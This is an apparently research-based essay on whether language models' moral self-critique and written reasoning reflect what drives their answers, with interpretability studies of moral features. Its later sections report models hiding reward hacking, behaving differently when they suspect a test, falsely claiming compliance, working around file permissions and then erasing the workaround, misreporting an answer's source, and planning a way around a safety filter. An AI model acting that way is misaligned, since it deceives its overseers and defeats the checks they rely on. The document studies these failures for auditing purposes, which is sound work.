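To see what the instruction did internally, Lee and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations over its first answer from those over its revised answer. They compared this shift with a steering vector, made separately by subtracting the average activations for toxic texts from those for non-toxic ones. The two pointed in similar directions, much more so than when the instruction was only to be more concise. The similarity held when they built the steering vector from a different collection of texts.

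The shift might be a result of the revision rather than its cause, since less toxic text will produce less toxic activations. To test this, Lee and colleagues added the shift to the activations of models that had not been told to revise anything. In all six models, the shift at its most effective setting reduced toxicity more than the instruction had, so it is enough to produce the behaviour. To show that the instruction depends on the shift, one would have to remove the shift while the instruction is in place and see whether the model stops improving.

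These models revised their answers when instructed to, without first writing a critique. The answers still improved, so stated reasons can't be necessary for this kind of correction. The paper's example also shows how little the improvement may involve. A model continued a fragment in which the narrator punches and kicks someone. The revision lowered the toxicity score from 0.98 to 0.001. Its language is milder and the kick now comes from the victim, but the narrator still punches the victim.

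The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2024 study found that the activations moved only a small distance, while Lee and colleagues found that they moved in a consistent direction. A small movement in the right direction can be enough to change the next word. The convergence study's "moral concept" may well be the same as Lee and colleagues' direction, although nobody has compared them in the same model. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call such a change superficial. It matters more to the regulator that the result follows the instruction, whichever result the instruction favours.

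All these text models are small, and most are old. Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B date from 2023 and the Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They answer without a long chain of thought, whereas today's leading models often write thousands of words before replying. The results show that self-correction can work without reasons, but a current model might use its reasons more.

### Why the critic may repeat the author's mistake

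A second opinion is useful when the second person makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that 10% of a model's rankings are unfair, and that an independent reviewer overlooks one in ten of those. Only 1% of all rankings will then be unfair and unnoticed. A model that reviews its own rankings uses the same weights that produced them. If it ranked a woman low because it treats postcodes as a legitimate measure of risk, it will probably treat them that way in the review too. If it overlooks six in ten unfair rankings for this reason, 6% of all rankings will be unfair and unnoticed.

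The same weights can produce different activations, however. While writing the list, the model may process little besides income and debts, and the instruction to look for unfairness can activate concepts that played no part before. Spotting a problem in a finished list may also be easier than avoiding it while writing. Self-critique should therefore work best when the model has the right concept but failed to apply it, and worst when the concept itself is wrong, for instance if the model does not count discrimination by postcode as discrimination.

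The 2024 study provides weak evidence that self-correction succeeds more often when the right answer already ranks high among the model's options. For questions about age, the right answer had an average rank of 2.46 in the successful cases and 2.79 in the failures. For religion, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.68 and 2.73.

Mathematics is a clearer test because the answers are not in dispute. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own solutions to school arithmetic problems without outside help. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than it fixed. A model reviewing its own moral judgements can also replace good answers with worse ones, and a bank would not notice because it has no answer key. The regulator should therefore include some perfectly fair lists in her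 tests and count how often the model finds fault with them.

Having a different model criticise the answer may help. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than those written by people or other models, even when human readers thought them equally good. A different model would not favour the answer for this reason. But developers train their models on much the same material, so two models from different companies may still overlook the same problem with postcodes.

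### Changing the reasons and planting an influence

Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the factors that produced the answer. One of the two main ways to test this is to edit the reasoning, as the regulator did with the critique. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. The answer changed often on some tasks and almost never on others. Larger models tended to depend less on what they had written.

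A more recent experiment shows that written reasoning can affect a model's actions as well as its answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied models that sometimes pursue undesirable goals covertly. The models' reasoning often included a suspicion that the situation was a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less frequent when they added them. Unfortunately, this means that the models' better behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test.

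The other method is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. The regulator could give the model the same application twice, once with a note saying that the branch manager would like to refuse it. If the model approves the first version and refuses the second, the note probably made the difference. She then reads the reasoning for the refusal. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 decisions change in this way and the model mentions the note in 50 of them. It has disclosed the influence in 25% of the cases where it mattered. (Some decisions would have changed by chance, so a careful experimenter repeats the runs and corrects for this.)

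Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they placed several worked examples before each question and ordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the real question and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Biasing the prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. When asked about stories involving social groups, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details from the story.

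These models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. One kind was a message stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving the answer stored there. Claude disclosed using this hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%, so both models usually gave the answer without saying where it came from.

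Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A planted hint is an unusual influence, and a model's failure to mention it does not make the rest of its reasoning useless. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a reader can learn a lot from written reasoning when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate steps, because those steps then have to appear in the text. If the model could have answered immediately, the text may be only a rationalisation.

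On this argument, a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how it answers moral questions. The difficulty of these questions usually lies in weighing a few considerations, and a model can answer most of them in one word. Wasson and colleagues could read a model's choice between two wrongs from its first token, before it had written any reasoning. The model's text may be more reliable for detecting deception in a long agentic task, where the model has to plan over many steps how to conceal something, than for learning why a model called a ranking fair.

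### Which moral theories do models cite?

The stated reasons are also harder to interpret if they change from one sentence to the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 everyday moral situations in four written steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the case from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another language model then divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the text relied on each.

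A model deciding whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence might begin with the duty to keep it, then consider what a good doctor would do, and finish with the harm that disclosure would prevent. The leading ethical theory changed between consecutive steps in 55.4% to 57.7% of cases, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

A leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a change of leader may be only a change of emphasis. People also move between duties and consequences when they think about a hard case. In an experiment with six OpenAI models, answering in steps raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 53.8% to 60.8% when the models could draw on any theory. Agreement was 53.4% when they had to keep to one. This is a reason to be cautious about self-critique that allows only one principle.

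The format of the question also shaped the reasons. All three models gave the most weight to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, at the third step, where the prompt asked for several perspectives. The researchers acknowledge that this wording may have led the models to weigh costs and benefits. If so, the stated reasons reflect the prompt's format and are only indirect evidence of what led the models to their verdicts.

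The study also reports very low "faithfulness" scores, between 0.185 and 0.191 out of 1. This score measures whether a switch of theory appears justified, as judged by a language model, not whether the reasons produced the verdict. It is also hard to interpret, partly because an answer with no switches automatically receives a 1. For Llama, the 17.7% of answers with no switches contributed 0.177 of its 0.191 average, so the answers that did switch must have averaged only about 0.02. Yet human annotators endorsed the switches as logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. Because the human and machine judges disagree so widely, the low scores are poor evidence that the models reason badly.

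The most useful results for an auditor connect the text to the activations or to later behaviour. Answers that often switched between moral theories were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks, so inconsistent reasoning may be a warning sign. Probes could also predict from a model's activations which theories it was drawing on, with 16.8% to 22.2% less error than a baseline that used only the step number. But when Huang and colleagues steered the models during their reasoning, the link between consistency and accuracy became stronger in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. The activations reflect the theories in the text, but it remains unclear how much those theories contribute to the verdict.

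### What the written reasoning leaves out in 2026

Auditors have more reason to look beyond the text with newer models. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a description in English. One network writes the description, and a second reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario. The model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. It declined and gave an ethical justification, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder reports that the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". The model may have refused because blackmail is wrong, because it was being tested, or for both reasons, but it gave only the first in its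 written answer. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, though in most of these the models rarely mentioned it.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway and added a line to its code saying it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the work, but the description of its activations mentioned a marker for "potential checkers". This is close to the case that should worry the bank most, because the added line falsely suggests compliance and the written reasoning does not show why the model added it.

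The descriptions are themselves unreliable. They get the general topic right about 64% of the time but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time, and they sometimes invent details. An auditor should treat a phrase such as "safety evaluation context" as a lead to check by other means. But the written reasoning also diverged from behaviour in a test that did not rely on these descriptions. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a set of forum notes on Anthropic's report, when Mythos Preview continued an attempt to compromise research, it was more likely than earlier models to act in ways that did not match its chain of thought.

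Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. This openness helps a reader who wants to know what the model is taking into account. Anthropic acknowledges that it also makes the model's good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

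The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that internal readouts connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic has not published how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the 43% is a minor problem or a reason to distrust the audit.

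In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi writes that the new model showed stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic did not think them strong enough to undermine its safety case. thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk of misalignment remained low. A model can be fairly safe overall even if its reasons are hard to read.

### What an auditor can take from the text

Written reasoning is better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If the model writes that it ranked the woman lower because of where she lives, the regulator should test this by changing the postcode. The regulator can conclude very little if the model never mentions the postcode, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention three quarters of the hints that changed its answers.

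This use of the text depends on how developers train their models. If they penalise reasoning that mentions postcodes, the model may stop ranking by postcode, or it may only stop writing about it. The second change is often easier to learn, and it looks the same from the outside. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. The position was less clear by August 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the topics of the company's report for that month, that chain-of-thought reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". A regulator should ask the bank's supplier about this before she gives the text any weight.

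She should also treat a self-critique as a claim to test. For a single unfair list, she could compare four versions of the procedure, repeating each several times because the model's output varies:

- The model writes its own critique and then revises the list.
- It revises the list without writing a critique.
- It revises the list after reading a critique that she has altered to blame something irrelevant.
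- It receives the original critique, but with an instruction only to make the list more concise.

If the first two versions produce the same new list, the critique was unnecessary. If altering the critique changes the list, the critique's content affects the result. If the woman moves up even when the instruction asks only for a shorter list, the critique can affect the ranking without an explicit request for fairness. That result would be good evidence that the stated reasons themselves have some influence, although the regulator would still not know whether the model had left out a more important reason.

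## What have researchers found inside language models that answer moral questions?

The regulator could test a model's stated reasons by looking in its activations for a representation of unfairness, then checking whether the answer depends on it. Researchers have done parts of this with models that answer moral questions. They have found directions in the activations that correspond to several moral concerns, and shifting the activations along these directions changes the models' answers. It is much less clear whether any of these directions represents a moral verdict.

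### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what the researcher has already decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to break every activation into a short list of ingredients that nobody has named in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is an activation h from a language model, and the autoencoder has to rebuild it as

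h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a fixed direction, each f is a strength that varies with the text, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths have to be zero for any given token. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders that had about 131,000 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with around 64 active at a time.

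The earlier example with two neurons and three features shows why this can help. A text about harm and medicine produced the activation (0, 1), and a probe along the harm direction read only 0.5. If the strengths can't be negative, the combination with the fewest features that produces (0, 1) is one part harm and one part medicine, which recovers the full strength of harm. A text about all three topics still produces (0, 0), and the combination with the fewest features is then empty, so all three topics are missed. A real autoencoder only approximates this because it also has to learn the directions and estimate the strengths.

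The result is a set of numbered features without names. To label them, Yu and colleagues sampled 50,000 web documents and selected up to 40 that activated each feature most strongly. From each document, they extracted the passage around the point of peak activation, with 64 tokens on either side, and asked the language model GPT-5.1 what the passages had in common. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first and to assign a moral category only if the evidence was strong. People then checked the descriptions. In Llama, the procedure identified separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

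Such a label summarises the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The feature may behave differently at ordinary activation strengths, and the label does not show what the model uses the feature for. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the labels as readable summaries and rely mainly on steering for evidence that the features matter.

### Do models keep different moral concerns apart?

Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Other psychologists think moral judgement reduces to perceived harm. Yu and colleagues examined which theory better fits the activations of 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training as assistants.

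The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, most written by a language model and reviewed by experts. As a control, they collected about as many scenarios in which somebody merely breaks a convention, such as by wearing slippers to a job interview. They calculated each foundation's direction by subtracting the average activation for the control scenarios from the average for the foundation's scenarios. This removes whatever the two sets share, such as sentence structure. The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to build the directions.

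In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to score higher along that foundation's direction than control posts. Pretraining on text is therefore enough to produce some distinctions between moral concerns. Further training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. For example, care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

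Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong. In a typical base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen control post 61% of the time, and authority was the easiest of the five foundations to separate from control posts. For loyalty the figure is 56%, and chance would give 50%. Both figures come from the layer with the greatest separation. The average differences over many posts are real, but an auditor could not use these directions to classify a single post.

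The five foundations also don't form five clear groups. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory pairs fairness with care. Care and sanctity were more isolated in most models. Yu and colleagues think this supports the view that morality has several dimensions, though they warn against reading it as a direct test of how people think. These results are better evidence that the models have more than one moral dimension than that they have Haidt's five.

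Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, asked a similar question about ethical theories. They used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate collections of labelled scenarios for deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality. For each collection, they trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of six models with 4 to 72 billion weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy for virtue ethics and 84% for utilitarianism.

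The researchers then tried each probe on the other collections. If a model had a single direction for "morally acceptable", a probe trained on any collection should work on all of them. The deontology probe correctly classified 67% of the virtue scenarios, and the commonsense probe only 51% of the justice scenarios, which is close to guessing. Their confidence stayed high even when they failed. Xu and colleagues concluded that models distinguish between the frameworks but represent them in overlapping ways.

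Later checks by Xu and colleagues weaken this conclusion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly learned how each collection was phrased. The team argues that the finding of uneven transfer still stands, because a probe that relied on surface cues would do equally well on every collection. That is true only for cues that all the collections share. A phrase peculiar to one collection would help the probe only there, so transfer would be uneven even in a model with only one direction for good and bad.

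A more practical idea in the same study is to use disagreement between probes as a warning. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes assign to the same label, the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

where c is a probe's confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the utilitarian probe is nearly undecided, at 0.45, the score falls to 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.05. The score is therefore high only when both probes are confident and disagree.

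Xu and colleagues had the models answer each scenario ten times. Scenarios with higher conflict scores produced more varied answers in the three models they report, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. The score therefore accounts for roughly 8% to 13% of the differences in how much the answers varied. The conflict itself may contribute less than this, because a difficult scenario could cause both the conflict and the variation, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. For now, a regulator who wants to know whether a model's answers vary would do better to ask it each question ten times than to rely on the conflict score.

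### Does changing the representation change the answer?

Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each foundation's direction, forwards and backwards, by up to 20% of the activations' usual size. They then had the models rate statements from a standard questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for the matching foundation rose and fell roughly linearly with the steering. The steering did little general damage, lowering scores by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models that were also tested on academic knowledge.

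The researchers tried every layer and reported the one with the steepest response among those that met their standard, so the figure of 68 means that almost every combination had at least one layer that worked. With dozens of layers to choose from, this is easier to achieve than success at a layer chosen beforehand, and is therefore weaker evidence. Other results make it unlikely that the effect is only an accident of this search or of one questionnaire's wording. Steering also shifted answers about political views and general values in the ways that moral psychology predicts. In four models, adding the ten autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction had a larger effect than adding the direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons.

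Xu and colleagues had less success. Steering along their probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make it choose the ethically correct option more often. The probes may have picked up something about the layout of the task.

The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities. In the questionnaire, a model rates statements about what matters morally, and there are no correct answers. In the benchmark, it has to recognise which act is wrong. Steering might make a model rate compassion more highly without making it better at noticing cruelty. If a supplier tells the bank that its model has a "fairness direction" that changes questionnaire answers, the bank still doesn't know whether the model can recognise an unfair ranking.

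In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (2025), Davide Liga and Liuwen Yu tested individual neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A normative stance is, roughly, the side a model takes on what somebody ought to do. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), Liga and Yu compared activations at the last token of contrasting prompts and used the differences to steer late feed-forward layers. They then ran causal tests on the neurons whose activations differed most, with neutral prompts as a control.

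The control is important because an intervention can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the moral question. Suppose that increasing one neuron's activation makes the model answer "no" when asked whether a man should lie to his wife. If the model also answers "no" when asked whether Paris is in France, the intervention has probably made it more likely to say "no" in general, and the neuron has no special connection to lying.

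### What is active while a model answers a dilemma?

In an observational study, Dasdan and colleagues gave 54 prompts to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that anyone can download, and recorded which neurons were unusually active. The first 17 prompts were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself. Another six put the model in a role, such as the head of a drug company who could mislead the public about a drug. The remaining 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. Fifteen varied how to divert the trolley, and 16 varied who the people were.

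The researchers used Transluce, a platform that describes single neurons rather than autoencoder features. One program proposes descriptions of a neuron based on the texts that activate it most. Another tries to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the platform keeps the description that predicts them best. After removing negative scores, the researchers had roughly 21,000 to 50,000 neurons for each prompt. They ranked these by how strongly each neuron was active relative to its own extremes.

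They gave a neuron an ethics label if its description contained a word from a fixed list, which includes "moral", "duty", "harm" and "safety". They also excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense. The audit distinguishes four targets, which answer different questions:

| Audit target | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of the recorded neurons have ethics labels? | About 5% in every group of prompts |
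| Ranking | How near the top of the list is the first one? | Median position 3 in the trolley versions and 9 elsewhere |
| Behaviour | What does the model recommend? | Of 31 trolley answers, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 gave no definite recommendation |
| Causal contribution | Do these neurons affect the recommendation? | Not measured |

The 5% is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable prompts about non-moral subjects, which might produce 5% too.

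The ranking result depends heavily on one neuron, whose description refers to "ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism, and action choices related to saving people". It ranked in the top ten in all 31 trolley versions. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethics label, the median rank of the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron dropped from 3 to 6 in one set of trolley versions and to 7 in the other. The share of ethics labels in the top ten fell from about 20% to 10%, the same share as for the other prompts.

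One trolley prompt happened to appear in two groups, with the same words but different spacing, which gives a hint of how much the ranks vary by chance. Its first ethics-labelled neuron ranked fourth in one run and second in the other, and the two runs shared only six of their top ten neurons. A single pair can't establish how much the ranks usually vary, but the researchers kept only one run of each prompt.

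Moral words in a prompt don't explain how high ethics-labelled neurons rank. A request to rank Haidt's moral foundations is full of such words, but its first ethics-labelled neuron was in position 78. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people brings these neurons to the top, but some of their prompts don't fit this. The first ethics-labelled neuron was in position 37 for a story about implanting false memories in a dying child and in position 2 for an abstract question about America's role in the world.

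Many of the other prominent neurons matched the prompt's setting. One described as "Override" ranked high when the model could divert the trolley by software, and one for "junction" ranked high when it could do so with a laser sensor. The phrase "tied up" coincided with a group of neurons for physical and medical restraint and bondage. The researchers hypothesize that a prompt's vocabulary determines which features are most prominent, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that neurons for particular words become active when those words appear, whether or not the neurons affect the answer.

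The trolley answers varied more than one would expect if the model only counted lives. When only the method of diverting the trolley changed, 11 of 15 answers recommended intervening and the other four gave no definite recommendation. When the people's identities changed, eight of 16 recommended intervening and seven gave no definite recommendation. The one answer against intervening concerned five wealthy people on the main track and one homeless person on the other. With the positions reversed, the model recommended saving the five homeless people. The model may favor homeless people, but the difference may also be chance, since there was only one answer to each version.

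### A moral topic is not a moral judgement

A feature that becomes active in moral cases may represent only what a text is about. Imagine that a model has one feature for discrimination as a topic and another for wrongdoing, and that a researcher records both for four texts:

| Text | Discrimination feature | Wrongdoing feature |
|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a woman because of her ethnic origin | High | High |
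| A bank trains its staff to ignore applicants' ethnic origin | High | Low |
| A plumber charges for work he never did | Low | High |
| A plumber mends a tap | Low | Low |

If the researcher compares only the bank's refusal with the mended tap, both features are high for the refusal and low for the tap. She could then find the feature for the topic of discrimination and wrongly conclude that the model recognises injustice. She can catch this mistake by also testing the two texts in the middle rows, one of which discusses discrimination without describing a wrong, while the other describes a wrong that doesn't involve discrimination.

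The prominent trolley neuron in Llama looks like a topic feature. It was in the top ten for every trolley version, whether the model recommended intervening, recommended against it, or gave no definite recommendation, so its presence there does not indicate the verdict. The neuron's exact strength might still be related to the verdict, but the audit could not test this properly because the neuron lists and trolley answers came from different runs.

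The directions in Yu and colleagues' study have a similar limitation. People break norms in both the moral and the control scenarios, so the difference between them mostly captures which kind of norm they break. Some of the autoencoder features plainly represent topics. In Qwen2.5-7B, one feature counted towards authority responds to "mentions of government and national leaders", so a news report that a president has visited a school could activate it without anyone judging the visit.

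Xu and colleagues came closer to studying verdicts, because they trained their probes on labels for right and wrong answers. But those probes were sensitive to rewording, and steering with them did not improve the models' choices. The other study, which examined kinds of moral concern, has stronger causal evidence.

### Can 5% of the neurons decide the case?

The 5% figure cannot show that ethics plays a small part in Llama's answers, partly because of how the researchers labelled the neurons. Their word list omits "suffering", "discrimination" and "consent", so a neuron for racial discrimination in lending could count as non-ethical. The list could also give an ethics label to a neuron for safety equipment.

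Even with a better word list, counting ethics-labelled neurons could miss the ones that determine a verdict. Suppose that a model has to judge a surgeon who operated on a patient against her will, and that 2,000 of the 40,000 neurons on its list have ethics labels. The patient's refusal decides the case, but the neuron that represents it may be labelled "patients declining treatment". Switching off that neuron might reverse the verdict, even if switching off all 2,000 ethics-labelled neurons changed only the wording. The model would then have based its verdict on the morally decisive fact, using a neuron that the count classes as medical.

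Dasdan and colleagues make the same point themselves. Representations of medical, legal, social and numerical facts can all be part of a competent moral judgement. In a trolley case, the most important consideration may be that five is more than one. A high share of neurons labelled as ethics-related would be just as inconclusive, because many of them might affect the answer as little as the 45 neurons in the Moral Machine network did.

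### From counting neurons to testing causes

To measure the fourth target, causal contribution, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the verdict changes. They can switch a neuron off (ablation), hold it at a chosen value (clamping), or replace its activation with the one from a run on a different prompt (patching). Dasdan and colleagues only recorded what the platform displayed, so they could see that a neuron was active but not whether the verdict depended on it.

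They propose a criterion called mechanistic alignment, based on causal contribution. A model is mechanistically aligned on a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions, even when the wording of the problems varies. The criterion doesn't require neurons dedicated to ethics or features described in moral terms, so the model that judged the surgeon through a medical neuron could satisfy it.

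The regulator can adapt the test with the flood-prone postcode to check this. Suppose a language model objects to the refusal of the woman's loan on the grounds that her postcode stands for ethnic origin. The regulator replaces the activations that represent the postcode with those from a second version of the file, in which the postcode marks a district that floods. This replacement should weaken the objection however the file is worded. If it does so only with the original wording, the model was probably responding to the wording.

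To apply the criterion to Llama, Dasdan and colleagues would also want several runs of each prompt, comparison prompts on non-moral subjects, and human checks of the neuron labels.

The criterion doesn't check whether the relevant facts count in the right direction. A model might conclude that the refusal was fair *because* the woman belongs to an ethnic minority. Her ethnic origin is ethically relevant here, and it might lead the model to this conclusion however the file is worded. The model would then pass the test while making the judgement the bank should fear.

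### Which grades do these studies bear on?

These studies show some of what moral self-evaluation requires, but they do not test for it. They do not concern filters, the first grade. The second grade requires a system to give a moral verdict on its own output when asked. The trolley answers show that Llama can often give a moral verdict when asked, but those verdicts were about lever-pullers and their victims.

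The Reddit post experiment is the most relevant to the third grade, representing a verdict. Yu and colleagues gave the models only the text of each post, without a moral question, and the activations still differed somewhat according to the moral concern involved. Activations can therefore contain moral information even when no one asks for it. The steering results are relevant to the fourth grade because they show that changing such information can change an answer. In both cases, however, the information concerned a kind of moral concern, and the researchers did not test whether the models represented their own outputs as wrong.

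A model that recognises unfairness in a story about another bank might not recognise it in a ranking it writes itself, just as people often notice favouritism in a colleague's hiring decisions before their own. To test this, a researcher would have to find a feature that represents unfairness in described cases, check that it doesn't just track the topic, and then measure it while the model produces an unfair ranking.

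The Llama audit recorded neuron activity during both the prompt and the response, but the platform's export does not show which token a neuron responded to. An ethics-labelled neuron near the top of the list may have responded to the dilemma or to the model's own sentences about it. In the trolley versions, the model also rated its confidence in its answer, usually at 8 or 9 out of 10. That is a self-assessment, but a model can be very confident in an answer it should not give.

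## Do models register that their own actions are wrong?

Researchers have to record a model's activations while it misbehaves to find out whether it registers its own wrongdoing, rather than wrongdoing in a story about someone else. Anthropic did this with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of partners in April 2026. In several episodes, features for guilt, manipulation or concealment were active while the model acted, but it usually went ahead anyway.

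### Guilt and concealment during the act

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model, describes how the researchers searched for such episodes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features for a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Software discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

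In one flagged episode, the model needed to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug in the training scenario, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. Anthropic worried that if training rewards a workaround the model represents as wrong, the model might learn to do things it represents as wrong in other tasks too, as in emergent misalignment.

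Two episodes from internal use were more serious, because the model also hid what it had done. In one, it lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way around the restriction and made the workaround erase itself. It added a comment giving a harmless reason for the clean-up, but features for strategic manipulation were active as the clean-up ran. In the other, it was told not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source, and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

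In the database episode, no worrying feature was active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that the search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. A feature that only tracked the topic of forbidden records would probably have been active earlier, since the instructions had already mentioned them.

Anthropic calls the cover-ups rare and has not seen them in the final version of the model. Ken Huang, in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, puts them at fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. A regulator would also need to know how often the guilt feature is active when the model does nothing wrong, which the search was not designed to measure. If the transcripts resemble the reference set, the search flags about 1% of them for each feature, whatever the model did. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would flag about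 1,000 for the guilt feature, and people would then pick out the striking ones. This is a sensible way to find misbehaviour, but it can't show how strongly the guilt feature correlates with misbehaviour.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article, takes the guilt feature at face value and concludes that the model did something it perceived as shameful. Anthropic drew more cautious conclusions about two similar episodes. In one, the model searched the computer for login credentials that nobody had given it. Features for security risks were active, and the researchers found evidence that the model represented the search as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. In the other, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way around it. Features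 for policy violations and secrecy were active, but other evidence from the activations suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate.

A model can represent that it is evading a check without representing the evasion as wrong. Similarly, a driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital knows she is breaking the law but does not think she is doing wrong. Most of the features in these episodes are about rules, risks and secrecy. The main exception is the guilt feature, which was active while the model gave the user roughly what they had asked for.

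### Changing the features

Anthropic also steered the model to test whether such features affect its behavior. The clearest result came from steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the case where the model searched for credentials. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model stopped searching and did the job by ordinary means, apparently without considering the search. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, but often because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering suppressed it.

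Anthropic thinks that the feature represents both the idea of the act and a negative attitude to it. In this explanation, strengthening the feature slightly makes the model think of the act, while strengthening it a lot makes the model refuse. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This fits the explanation, but the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so emotion is at most a small part of the feature. If moral features generally work like this, a regulator who slightly strengthened a model's unfairness feature might get a more discriminatory ranking.

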